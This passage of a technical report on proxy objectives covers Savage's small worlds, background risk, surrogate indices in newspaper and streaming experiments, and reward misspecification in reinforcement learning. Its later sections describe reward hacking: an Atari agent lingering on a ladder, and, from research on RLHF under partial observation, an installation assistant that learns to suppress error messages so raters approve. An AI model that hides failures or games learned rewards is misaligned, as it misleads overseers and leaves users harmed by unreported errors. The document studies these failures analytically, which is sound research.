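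Jones's choices in the small world are sound, because 0.75 × 2 gives the correct value of 1.5. Errors can arise when someone uses his utilities without his probabilities, or the reverse. An adviser who knew that the convertible was worth 2 and that the holiday had an even chance would value the first ticket at 1. She would tell him to swap it for a sure prize worth 1.2, and he would lose 0.3. Another adviser might take 0.75 as his real belief and have him pay too much for non-refundable flights.

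The cause is the same as when the factory owner's proxy left out her action. A proxy that depended on both the prize and the state would value the convertible at 3 or 1, and would work with the real probabilities. The small-world utility depends on the prize alone. For that to be enough, the difference in value between the prizes must not depend on the state:

$$\mathbb{E}[h-g \mid B] = \mathbb{E}[h-g] \quad \text{for every } B \text{ with } P(B) > 0.$$

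The postulates offer some protection. One of them requires that bets reveal the same ranking of events by probability whatever the prizes are. Suppose Jones could also win the sedan, which is worth 2 to him with or without the holiday. He would be indifferent between winning it if the holiday happens and winning it if the holiday falls through, although he prefers the first ticket when the prize is the convertible. This violates the postulate and exposes the problem. But with only two prizes the postulate holds automatically, and with more it can still hold if the state changes all their values in proportion. (Another postulate requires events of arbitrarily small probability, which Jones could supply by adding the spin of an unrelated wheel to each state.)

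Savage's example of a pseudo-microcosm is a square in which every point is equally likely. The small world records only the point's horizontal position, but every prize is a multiple of a single function h of the point's full position. Q weights each vertical strip in proportion to the total of h within it, which matches the strip's area only in special cases.

A pseudo-microcosm is a real microcosm if it has two prizes, such as the sedan and nothing, whose values are constant in the grand world. But judging whether a prize's value is constant requires knowledge of the grand world, and Savage admits that a conversation with Francesco Brambilla forced him to face this difficulty. He thought the danger of being misled was remote, but he had no practical test for it and called this "ground for caution". Drawing numbered tickets from a drum seemed to him the safest case, because the numbers drawn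 have nothing to do with how much anyone would enjoy a car.

### Shafer's objection

In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argues that Savage's case for maximising expected utility relies on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted. In his view, people construct their preferences and probabilities rather than finding them ready-made, and they also construct the small worlds in which they make these judgements. He therefore sees an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares someone's problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is not always convincing, and sometimes another kind of argument is better.

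Savage answers the first point in his book. He knew that people often violate his postulates, and meant them mainly as a way to "police my own decisions for consistency". If he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h, and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and found it easy to reverse one of the preferences. Experiments showing that other people have such preferences don't refute a standard of that kind, but they make it harder to claim that everyone would accept it on reflection.

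Savage and Shafer are closer on small worlds than they look. Savage felt safe with the lottery drum, which is a pure game of chance. His condition also provides a definite test of Shafer's analogy, which is whether the prizes differ by the same amount in every state. Jones's holiday fails this test. A designer who already has a U and a probability distribution can apply it without settling whether people ought to obey the postulates.

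### A hidden risk to wealth

Economists have studied a simpler case in more detail. A person is deciding about one risk while another, which she cannot control, hangs over her wealth. Early work on choice under uncertainty took initial wealth as fixed. Hildreth and Tesfatsion, in *A Model of Choice with Uncertain Initial Prospect*, replaced it with an uncertain prospect. If x is the wealth she can see and e is the hidden gain or loss, or *background risk*, her true utility is u(x + e). Integrating out e gives the *derived utility*

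$$v(x) = \mathbb{E}[u(x+e)].$$

As long as e is independent of x under every option open to her, v is an exact reduction, by the iterated-expectation argument of the previous section. Even an independent hidden risk can affect her decision, so u(x) can't always replace v.

Let u be the natural logarithm of wealth. Savage traces this choice to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed that the value of an extra ducat is inversely proportional to the wealth someone already has. Savage thought nobody had found a better general-purpose utility for money over a moderate range of wealth. But at the extremes, it implies that a millionaire would be indifferent between keeping his million and tossing a coin for either ten thousand dollars or a hundred million, which Savage found preposterous.

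Suppose a woman can see wealth of 100, and someone offers her a fair coin toss in which she loses 5 or gains 7. Ignoring any hidden risk, she compares

$$\text{bet: } \tfrac12\ln 95 + \tfrac12\ln 107 = 4.613$$

$$\text{no bet: } \ln 100 = 4.605$$

and accepts. Now suppose she also faces a hidden loss of either 0 or 90, equally likely and independent of the coin. Without the bet her wealth is really 100 or 10. With it, her wealth is 95, 107, 5 or 17, each with probability ¼:

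$$\text{bet: } \tfrac14(\ln 95 + \ln 107 + \ln 5 + \ln 17) = 3.417$$

$$\text{no bet: } \tfrac12(\ln 100 + \ln 10) = 3.454$$

She should refuse. If she ignores the hidden loss and accepts, she loses about 0.037 in utility, which is equivalent to giving up 3.6% of her wealth in every outcome.

The hidden loss changes how much the stakes matter, even though the coin is the same and carries no information about the loss. Losing 5 is a nuisance to someone with 100, but it is half the wealth of someone with 10, and the chance of gaining 7 doesn't make up for it. With log utility, this bet is worth taking only at a wealth above 17.5, and the woman doesn't know whether she has more or less than that.

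Replacing the hidden loss with its average, 45, would not help either. It would leave her with 55, and the bet would again look worth taking (an expected utility of 4.020 with the bet against 4.007 without it). Smaller stakes would help. If she could lose 2.50 or gain 3.50, she should accept with or without the hidden loss. This fits a point that Savage takes from Bernoulli, that utility is close to a straight line over small changes in wealth, so a person can go by the average gain.

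### Which attitudes to risk survive the averaging

Economists measure caution by *absolute risk aversion*, r(w) = −u″(w)/u′(w), which is the rate at which the value of an extra unit of money falls as wealth rises, as a proportion of that value. For log utility it is 1/w, so it is 0.01 at a wealth of 100 and 0.1 at a wealth of 10. The risk aversion of the derived utility is a weighted average of these figures:

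$$-\frac{v''(x)}{v'(x)} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[u'(x+e)\,r(x+e)]}{\mathbb{E}[u'(x+e)]}$$

Each possible hidden outcome has a weight proportional to its probability times the value of an extra unit of money if it happens. An extra unit is worth ten times as much at a wealth of 10 as at 100, so the bad outcome gets a weight of 10/11 and the good one 1/11. These weights are Savage's Q when the prize is a small sum of money. The woman behaves as if the hidden loss had a probability of 10/11, although she knows it is ½. Her risk aversion is about 0.092, nine times what it would be if her wealth of 100 were secure.

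Some features of u always carry over to v after averaging, including a preference for more money and a dislike of risk. Comparisons of risk aversion between people do not always carry over. In *Risk Aversion with Random Initial Wealth*, Romer, Kihlstrom and Williams (1981) consider two people, one more risk averse than the other at every level of wealth. Each faces two independent risks and can pay to get rid of one while keeping the other. They prove that the more risk-averse person will pay more if, for at least one of the two people, risk aversion never rises with wealth. They also give an example in which risk aversion rises with wealth for both people and the result fails. Nachman also studied when averaging preserves the relation "more risk averse", in *Preservation of More risk averse under expectations* (1982).

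The weights explain the condition. The value of extra money falls faster with wealth for the more cautious person, so her average leans further towards outcomes in which she is poor. If risk aversion is highest there, this makes her look more cautious still. If it is lowest there, the lean works against her. Suppose two people are equally likely to end up poor or rich, and both have a risk aversion of 0.01 when poor and 0.05 when rich. In between, it rises earlier for the first person, so that extra money is worth a tenth as much to her when rich as when poor, compared with half as much for the second person. Their averages are then

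$$\frac{0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.05}{1.1} \approx 0.014 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.05}{1.5} \approx 0.023.$$

The person who was at least as cautious at every level of wealth is now the less cautious of the two. So a designer who learns which of two people is more cautious when their wealth is secure cannot assume that the same person will be more cautious when both face a hidden risk.

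Later work examined how a hidden risk affects one person's choices. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Proper Risk Aversion*, call risk aversion *proper* if an independent, undesirable lottery can never make another undesirable lottery desirable. *Standard Risk Aversion* (1993) gives a stronger condition, under which an unavoidable, undesirable risk also reduces the best amount to invest in an independent risky asset. This condition holds when absolute risk aversion and a related measure, absolute prudence (−u‴/u″), both decrease with wealth. For log utility, these are 1/w and 2/w, which both decrease as wealth w rises. Therefore, the only mistake someone with log utility can make by overlooking an independent, undesirable risk is to accept bets she should refuse.

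### Where independence matters, and what else is needed

All of this assumes that the hidden risk is independent of the bet. Suppose instead that the coin is tied to the hidden loss. The visible outcomes and their odds are the same as before, but the true expected utilities are quite different:

| The bet | Possible final wealth | Expected utility | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin independent of the hidden loss | 95, 107, 5 or 17 | 3.417 | Refuse |
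| Coin wins exactly when the loss is 90 | 95 or 17 | 3.694 | Accept |
| Coin loses exactly when the loss is 90 | 107 or 5 | 3.141 | Refuse |

Refusing is worth 3.454 in every case. In the second row, the bet works as insurance. The derived utility v assigns 3.417 to all three bets because it applies the same distribution of e at every level of visible wealth. When e is not independent of the bet, the woman has to average over e separately for each bet and each result.

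Independence lets her use one v for every bet, but to replace v with u she needs a further condition on the utility function. One sufficient condition is *additivity*, which means that true utility is a sum U(x, e) = a(x) + b(e), where a depends on what she sees and b on what she doesn't. If no option changes the distribution of e, the second term cancels, as does the happiness of the distant people whom Wentworth's agent cannot affect, and she can rank her options by a(x) alone.

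Suppose the hidden loss falls on her brother, who also has 100, and her utility is the log of her own wealth plus the log of his. His part adds 3.454 whether she bets or not. Betting now has an expected utility of 8.067 and refusing has 8.059, so she should accept, as she would if she left him out of the calculation. This would be true even if the coin were correlated with his loss, because no term in the sum depends on both her wealth and his. Additivity is sufficient for ignoring the hidden risk, but not necessary. If her absolute risk aversion were constant, an independent hidden risk to her own wealth would only multiply u by a positive number, a case of the *utility independence* discussed in a later section.

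The factory owner's utility is already additive. If she were choosing between two ways of raising output that did not affect safety, she could ignore safety and still choose correctly. But cutting maintenance makes the plant more likely to be unsafe. If she ignores safety, cutting maintenance scores 9 and adding machinery scores 6, which reverses their true order.

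## Long-term outcomes predicted from early measurements

In 2018 the *Boston Globe* wanted to choose which digital subscribers to offer a discount to so that it would earn the most from them over the next three years. An experiment measuring three-year revenue would not have produced an answer until 2021. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), Yang, Eckles and colleagues describe how they helped the newspaper decide sooner by replacing each subscriber's three-year revenue with a prediction based on the first six months after the offer.

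Here the outcome is unobserved only because it has not happened yet. In AIDS trials, for example, the amount of virus in patients' blood changes well before researchers can compare death rates. Statisticians call such an early measurement a *surrogate* for the later outcome.

The factory owner could repair her proxy by recording her action along with her output. The *Globe* could not do this, because its discount was new and no old records linked it to three-year revenue. Its proxy had to leave out the discount, which is safe only under surrogacy.

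### The surrogate index

Let C stand for what the newspaper knows about a subscriber before it acts, S for the early measurements, and Y for her long-term revenue. The observed variables X are C and S together, and the true utility is simply Y. The *surrogate index* is the average long-term outcome of people in a historical dataset who had the same characteristics and the same early measurements:

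$$V(c,s) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[Y \mid c,s]$$

This method integrates out the long-term outcome, using the historical data to estimate its distribution. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang named it in 2019, building on Xu and Zeger's earlier finding that several early measurements can predict better than one because a treatment may affect the outcome in several ways.

To judge a new action a, an analyst runs a short experiment, computes V for everyone in it and compares the averages. Three assumptions make this correct, and each of them justifies one step of the argument:

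$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(a),c] &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y \mid a,c] && \text{(unconfoundedness)}\\
&= \sum_s p_{\text{new}}(s \mid a,c)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y \mid a,c,s] && \text{(iterated expectations)}\\
&= \sum_s p_{\text{new}}(s \mid a,c)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y \mid c,s] && \text{(surrogacy)}\\
&= \sum_s p_{\text{new}}(s \mid a,c)\,V(c,s) && \text{(comparability)}
\end{aligned}$$

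*Unconfoundedness* means that among people with the same characteristics, those who receive the action would, without it, have fared the same as those who don't. Everyone must also have some chance of receiving each action. A randomised experiment guarantees both conditions, even if some people are more likely than others to receive the action.

Surrogacy, which Prentice proposed in 1989 as a test for surrogates in clinical trials, lets an analyst who knows s ignore the action when predicting the long-term outcome. For the *Globe*, it would hold if what subscribers read and paid in the first six months captured the discount's entire effect on three-year revenue.

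*Comparability* means that people with the same characteristics and early measurements have the same long-term prospects in the new sample as in the old one. In an example from Yang and colleagues, it could fail if only very dedicated subscribers read certain kinds of article on their own initiative, but an offer induces casual subscribers to read them too. The index would then score the casual subscribers as if they were dedicated. Comparability would also fail if the newspaper changed its definition of reading an article. Yang and colleagues consider it a very strong assumption that is often not exactly true, but more plausible if the historical data include similar offers.

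Adding more early measurements can help secure surrogacy but make comparability harder to satisfy. If the measurements revealed exactly who had received the discount, the action would add no information to them and surrogacy would hold automatically. But then no one in the historical data would have the same measurements as the recipients, and the index would have to extrapolate.

### When the best policy survives

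Yang and colleagues prove that if all three assumptions hold, every targeting policy has the same expected value on the index as on the long-term outcome. The reduction is therefore exact, and the best policy is the same under both.

Yang and colleagues also show that choosing the best policy requires less than this. To choose between two actions for a subscriber, the newspaper only needs to know which is better, not by how much. If the index and the long-term outcome agree on which action is better for every kind of subscriber and every pair of actions, the same policy is best for both, even if the index gets the size of every effect wrong. They call this condition *sign preservation*, and it can replace both surrogacy and comparability.

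Sign preservation doesn't make the reduction exact, because the index may still misrank policies other than the best one. Suppose a discount gains the newspaper $10 per subscriber in one half of its subscribers and loses it $1 per subscriber in the other half, while the index predicts a gain of $1 and a loss of $5. Either way, the best policy is to offer the discount only to the first group. But if the newspaper had to treat everyone alike, the discount would gain it $4.50 per subscriber on average, while the index would predict a loss of $2. Sign preservation is therefore enough only if the newspaper can treat each kind of subscriber separately.

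When the index picks the wrong action for someone, the utility loss is the true difference between the two actions for that person. Mistakes are frequent for people whom a discount barely affects, so each of these mistakes loses little utility. But if the newspaper knows little about its subscribers, it has to group those who benefit with those who don't. Many of the average effects are then close to zero, where a small bias is enough to change the sign of the estimate.

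Athey and colleagues also derived a limit on the bias that a failure of surrogacy can cause in an average effect:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{var}(Y)}{\mathrm{var}(A)}\,(1-R^2_{Y \mid S})(1-R^2_{A \mid S})}$$

Here A is 1 for people who receive the treatment and 0 for the rest, and each R² is the share of variation that the early measurements explain. Suppose revenue has a standard deviation of $100, half of the subscribers get the discount, and the early measurements explain 90% of the variation in revenue and 5% of the variation in who was treated. In the worst case, the bias would be $62, so an index that predicts revenue very well may still be a poor guide to an effect of $10 or $20.

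### The newspaper experiments

The first experiment drew on about 45,000 subscribers, of whom 806 received an email in August 2018 saying that their price had dropped from $6.93 a week to $4.99 for eight weeks. The researchers assigned the discount at random, but gave people who seemed likely to cancel a higher chance of getting it. The surrogates were revenue and the number of articles each subscriber read in 20 sections of the website, both over six months.

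The policy learned from the index would give the discount to 21% of subscribers. Based on the index, the estimated gain in three-year revenue is $40 per subscriber compared with giving no one the discount (95% confidence interval $10 to $75). Some subscribers with a very low risk of cancelling were more likely to get the discount than those with the highest risk.

A second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers and gave 5,688 of them one of six offers: a thank-you email, a $20 gift card or one of four discounts. The best policy according to the index divided nearly all subscribers about equally among no offer, the email and the two smallest discounts, for a predicted gain of $30 per subscriber ($12 to $50). The two policies together had a projected value of $4–5 million over three years, also based on the index.

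By February 2020, the researchers had 18 months of actual revenue from the first experiment and could check the index against it. A policy learned from the index earned $8 less per subscriber than one learned from the actual revenue, with a confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies agreed on 72% of subscribers. Policies that maximised early revenue did not detectably beat treating no one. Neither did a policy learned from an index based on only the first month, before anyone could react to the discount ending.

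The index did better than the obvious simpler proxy, which is the comparison that matters most to a firm that cannot wait for the long-term outcome. But the test cannot distinguish a modest loss from no loss, and it covers only half of the three years.

### Two ways surrogacy fails

A treatment may affect the outcome by a route that the early measurements miss. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the search engine Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users put more effort into refining their queries, but they gradually lost confidence and came back less often. The change would have looked like an improvement on an index that treated effort as a sign of interest and did not measure confidence. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) notes that effects can also bypass the early measurements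 because many online treatments continue after those measurements end and can keep affecting people.

Richer measurements can help with this problem, but they may not solve the problem of a hidden common cause of the early measurement and the outcome. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) show in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* that surrogacy can fail because of such a cause, even if the treatment acts only through the early measurements. For instance, people with a lot of free time watch more on a streaming service and are also more likely to keep their subscription.

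Suppose half of a service's subscribers have free time and half are busy. Those with free time stay with probability 90%, however much they watch. Busy subscribers stay with probability 90% if they watch a lot and 40% if they don't. The service then changes its home page to promote long series, which attracts people with free time and puts off some of the busy ones.

| Subscribers | Watch a lot, old page | Watch a lot, new page | Stay, old page | Stay, new page |
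|---|---|---|---|---|
| With free time | 80% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Busy | 20% | 10% | 50% | 45% |
| All | 50% | 55% | 70% | 67.5% |
| Prediction of the index | | | 70% | 72% |

On the old page, 90% of heavy viewers and 50% of light viewers stayed, so the index assigns them those values. On the new page, 55% of subscribers are heavy viewers, so the index predicts that 0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 50% = 72% will stay. Viewing and the index both rise, but more subscribers leave, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*.

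The new page affects staying only through viewing, and watching more never makes anyone more likely to leave. The index fails because the new page changes who the light viewers are. Before the new page, one in five light viewers had free time. Now none do, so only 40% of light viewers stay. The page someone saw therefore helps predict whether she will stay even when her viewing is known, which violates surrogacy. If the service recorded free time and included it in C, the index would give the correct figure of 67.5%.

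A company with old experiments might test surrogacy by checking whether the treatment still predicts the outcome among people with the same early measurements. Yang and colleagues warn that a hidden common cause can create this link even if the treatment affects the outcome only through those measurements.

### Learning from past experiments

Companies that run many experiments can get around the hidden cause by using the experiments as what statisticians call *instruments*. Suppose, unlike in the table, that watching a lot made everyone 10 percentage points more likely to stay, from 80% to 90% for people with free time and from 40% to 50% for busy people. On the old page, 82% of heavy viewers and 48% of light viewers would stay. The index would put the effect of heavy viewing at 34 points, 24 of which are due to free time. A randomised experiment has about the same share of busy people in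 each group, so free time doesn't distort the comparison. If the experiment raised the share of heavy viewers by 5 points, it would raise the share who stay by half a point, and dividing 0.5 by 5 gives 0.1, the correct effect of 10 points.

Most experiments have very small effects, so much of the difference between their groups is due to chance. If one group happens to contain more people with free time, both viewing and staying will be higher in that group, and the bias returns. Adding more experiments of the same size does not remove it. Bibaut and colleagues therefore split each group at random and measure the effect on viewing in one part and the effect on staying in the other, so that the chance differences in the two parts are unrelated.

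This repair's main assumption is that the effect of the early measurement does not depend on the hidden cause in a way that distorts the average. In the table, the effect does depend on the hidden cause, because heavy viewing makes busy people more likely to stay and makes no difference to the rest. Suppose an earlier experiment had raised the share of heavy viewers among busy people from 20% to 30% and had not affected the others. Heavy viewing would have gone up by 5 points overall, as with the new page, but the share who stay would have *risen* by 2.5 points. No function of viewing alone can predict both results, so the repair does not work for the example used to illustrate the paradox.

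Bibaut and colleagues also allow for some bypassing effects if other early measurements track the missing route closely enough. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), which studies unobserved confounding, likewise replaces the ordinary index with a "proximal" approach, meaning one that uses proxies for a hidden cause.

*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) presents a later version of the repair that allows almost any relation between early measurements and the outcome. A limited number of experiments can't determine the whole relation, but they can determine the effect of a new treatment if its early results are a weighted combination of those of past treatments. When this was only approximately true in the paper's simulations, the corrected estimates did not seem to converge on the right answer as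 the number of experiments grew.

Hartog and colleagues predict the long-term effect of a new experiment from its short-term effects, rather than predicting individual outcomes. They treat each past experiment as one data point and use only those that most resemble the new one. Using 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, they predict the effect on day 55 from the first 20 days. They found evidence against both surrogacy and comparability in these data, and report that their method predicts better than the alternatives they tested.

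It also needs much less data on each person, but many more experiments. And it assumes that the new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones, or at least as those that closely match it. If half of a service's past experiments had resembled the new home page and half had resembled the earlier experiment with busy viewers, a 5-point rise in heavy viewing would predict no effect on staying, which would be right on average but wrong for every experiment. Hartog and colleagues suggest that companies could also match on other facts about an experiment, such as its region or target population. These would help here only if they differed between the two kinds of experiment.

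### Tests against later results

Sigerson and colleagues asked 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities how often early measurements mislead in practice. Most thought that a treatment rarely has opposite effects in the short and the long run, and that published cases exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. In 200 experiments at Netflix, a launch decision made after two weeks would have matched the one made after two months 95% of the time.

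*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), which also covers 200 tests at Netflix, reports less favorable results. If Netflix launched every change with a significant positive effect on the index, 79% of those changes would also have a significant positive effect after two months. But it would launch only 65% of the changes that have such an effect after two months, and it would need about 53% more experiments to achieve the same gains as waiting for the two-month results.

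The two sets of figures are compatible. About 79% of the two-month results were not significant, so the right decision was usually not to launch, which the index could easily match. If half of the significant results were positive, about 21 of the 200 changes should have been launched. The index would select 14 of them, miss seven and wrongly select about four others. That makes 11 mistakes in 200 decisions, or about 95% agreement.

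Two months may also be too short to reveal the worst failures. Facebook removed some quality checks from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Removing the checks on clickbait and on sites that exist to show advertisements had the largest effects. When YouTube instead demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games and some pricing experiments among the cases where such reversals are most common.

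Predictions from purely historical data have a worse record. In a 21-month experiment that varied the number of advertisements on the music service Pandora, several such methods gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. The experts still thought a biased index could lead to good decisions. They also found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the outcome itself.

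Rare reversals are a small problem when a company tests a random assortment of changes, but the problem is larger when a company or a program searches for whatever raises early activity the most, because such a search will find clickbait, among other things.

### Credit for the future at every step

The surrogate index counts the expected future once, at the end of the early period. But an AI system trained by reinforcement learning receives a reward at every step. If this reward includes the good that is expected to follow, the system can be rewarded repeatedly for the same future good.

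Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study this mistake. They distinguish the *reward* of a state, which is how good it is to be there, from its *value*, which includes the rewards that should follow. Vegetables may have high value to someone who dislikes the taste but wants to be healthy. A proxy *conflates* the two if, apart from its scale and starting point, it is a mixture

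$$\hat r(s) = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s),$$

where r is the true reward, V∗ is the value under the best policy and β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1.

The example has three states. In the *common state*, which has a reward of 0, an agent that tries to leave has a small probability ε at each step of reaching the *instrumental goal*, the means, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, the end, which has a large reward M. After one step in the terminal goal, it returns to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step.

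Let M be 101 and ε be 1/98. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 98 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. It earns 101 − 1 = 100 in 100 steps, an average of 1 per step, which is the best possible. An agent that stops at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible. Reaching the means still has a high value because the agent has got past a wait of 98 steps, each worth an average of 1.

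| State | True reward | Value relative to the common state | Proxy with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 98 | 3.95 |
| Terminal goal | 101 | 100 | 100.95 |

The proxy ranks the end far above the means and gives the end nearly its true reward, but optimising it still causes a utility loss of 2 per step. An agent that stays at the means collects a proxy reward of 3.95 per step, while one that completes the round trip collects (3.95 + 100.95)/100, or about 1.05 per step, so the optimiser stays at the means.

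Theorem 1 in the paper generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the average proxy reward has a true average reward of −1. Staying at the means earns false credit of roughly βM per step, because the value of being there grows with the prize ahead. Going for the prize earns only about εM per step, because the agent can't get it often. When the end is hard to return to, even a small β can exceed ε. A bigger prize doesn't help the agent leave, since it raises both quantities in the same proportion.

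The agent is thus rewarded for the prospect of reaching the end for as long as it does not reach it. A designer could avoid this by rewarding *changes* in value. The agent would get 98 for reaching the means, 2 more for reaching the end, and −100 for returning to the common state. These rewards sum to zero over a round trip, and staying at the means earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues developed a general method of this kind in 1999. The deductions are essential. Marklund and colleagues mention a 1998 program, learning to ride a simulated bicycle, that got a reward for moving closer to its goal but no deduction for moving away. It circled the goal indefinitely, at varying distances.

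### How a learned reward comes to include value

Designers sometimes reward progress on purpose to speed up learning, but the mistake can also come from people's choices. In a common method, a person compares short clips of an agent's behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to her choices. The method assumes that she compares only the rewards within each clip, but she may prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position.

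Suppose she compares single-step clips that start from the same state. The starting state's reward is common to both clips and cancels, so her choice depends only on the values of the states they end in. The program cannot represent value, so it has to treat the difference as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals value plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the example, the agent would collect 98 per step at the means. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

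In a 2018 study, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because it kept receiving reward, whereas completing the level would have ended the game and any further reward.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture. They think the danger is greatest where the best states are hard to revisit and some promising states are easy to remain in but unpleasant or costly. They imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. Therapists ask these patients to resist the urge for a minute, then for longer. If the learned reward includes credit for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the system earns the most reward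 by repeating the one-minute exercise forever.

The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describe a possible remedy. The program assumes that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state it ends in, and it learns reward and value as separate functions. An agent can then optimise the reward alone. This depends on that assumption being accurate, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate reward from value perfectly. In the three-state example, the agent stays at the means whenever value makes up more than about 2% of the mixture.

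## Human raters who see part of what an AI system does

People who compare clips of an agent's behaviour often don't see everything that matters, though this report has so far assumed they do. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to judge videos of its attempts. From the camera's angle, a hand in front of the ball could look like a hand holding it, and people sometimes approved of attempts that had grasped nothing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that such training optimises an average of the true utility over what might have happened, given what the rater saw.

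*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a system on a reward function fitted to people's comparisons of clips or answers. Developers have used RLHF or variants of it for chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When Lang and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatGPT users could give an answer a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages it drew on, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on that feedback.

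Let s stand for a full history, meaning every state the world went through during a clip. The *true return* G(s) is the sum of the rewards for those states and plays the part of true utility. The standard assumption is that a rater who sees two histories prefers s to s′ with probability

$$P(s \succ s') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G(s)-G(s'))\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where β measures how consistent she is. If β is 1, a history that is better by 2 points wins 88% of the time. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in return, so with unlimited comparisons the program can work out G up to a constant, and a constant makes no difference to which policy is best.

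### Averaging with the rater's beliefs

Lang and colleagues change one assumption. The rater now sees only an observation o = O(s), such as a log file, but still cares about the whole history. She therefore forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened and judges the clip by its average return under that belief:

$$(B \cdot G)(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

This is integrating out, with the observation as X and the rest of the history as Y. Unusually, the distribution comes from the rater's beliefs. Neither she nor the designer has to write it down, because it affects the program only through her choices. Her beliefs don't have to be accurate either, since the theory allows B to be any set of probabilities that sum to 1 for each observation.

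The learning program knows nothing about this. It assumes that she saw the full history, and so it credits each history with the return she assigned to its observation. If the same history always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the training maximises

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[(B \cdot G)(O(s))\big] \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[G(s)].$$

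Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. With limited data, the learned reward will also contain errors unrelated to what raters can see. These errors are covered in the next section.

Wentworth's agent could safely average out her hidden variables because her proxy included all her observations and actions. Lang and colleagues assume that the AI system sees the full state of the world, but the rater's proxy omits part of that state and the commands the system gave. Training can therefore find actions that change which hidden states produce a good-looking observation without changing what the rater infers from it.

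J_obs equals J for every policy when the rater knows exactly which policy produced the clip, knows how the world works, and updates her beliefs perfectly. Her average is then the correct conditional expectation for that policy, so by the law of iterated expectations, its mean over the policy's clips is the policy's true expected return. She could also calculate that return without seeing the clip. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. It also requires a different belief for each policy, so it doesn't yield a single proxy. If she saw nothing, she would value every clip from the same policy equally, and the program couldn't learn anything from her comparisons of them.

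### Hiding an error message

The main example in *When Your AIs Deceive You* is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also change the installation command so that it discards any error message. If the installation then fails, the user loses a further r (1 in the experiments) because she was not told.

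The rater sees only the log. A successful installation appears in it whether or not the assistant hides errors, and a failure appears under ordinary logging. But if the log has an entry for the drivers and none for CUDA, the assistant may have stopped, or it may have failed and hidden the error. Let h be the probability the rater gives to a hidden failure.

Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time and h is also one half. Stopping has a true return of 1, and a hidden failure has a true return of 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. The rater therefore values a silent log at ½ × 1 + ½ × (−5) = −2. She values a log that shows an error message at −4, its true return, and one that shows a success at 11. Hiding a failure therefore makes it look 2 points better to her, although it lowers the true return by 1 point.

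| After installing the drivers, the assistant | True return, 50% chance of success | Rated return, h = 50% | True return, 10% chance of success | Rated return, h = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA with ordinary logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first pair of columns, the best policy is to try CUDA with ordinary logging, but training selects the policy that hides errors, for a utility loss of 0.5. This happens whenever the rater values a silent log above an error message, which works out as

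$$h < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With r = 1, training favours concealment unless she is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. This threshold falls as r grows, because a more serious hidden failure makes silence look worse to her.

### Two ways to gain approval at the expense of utility

To describe such failures in general, Lang and colleagues compare the rater's estimate of each history with its true return. Write G_obs(s) for her estimate, (B·G)(O(s)). The *overestimation error* and *underestimation error* are

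$$E^{+}(s) = \max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big), \qquad E^{-}(s) = \max\big(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big),$$

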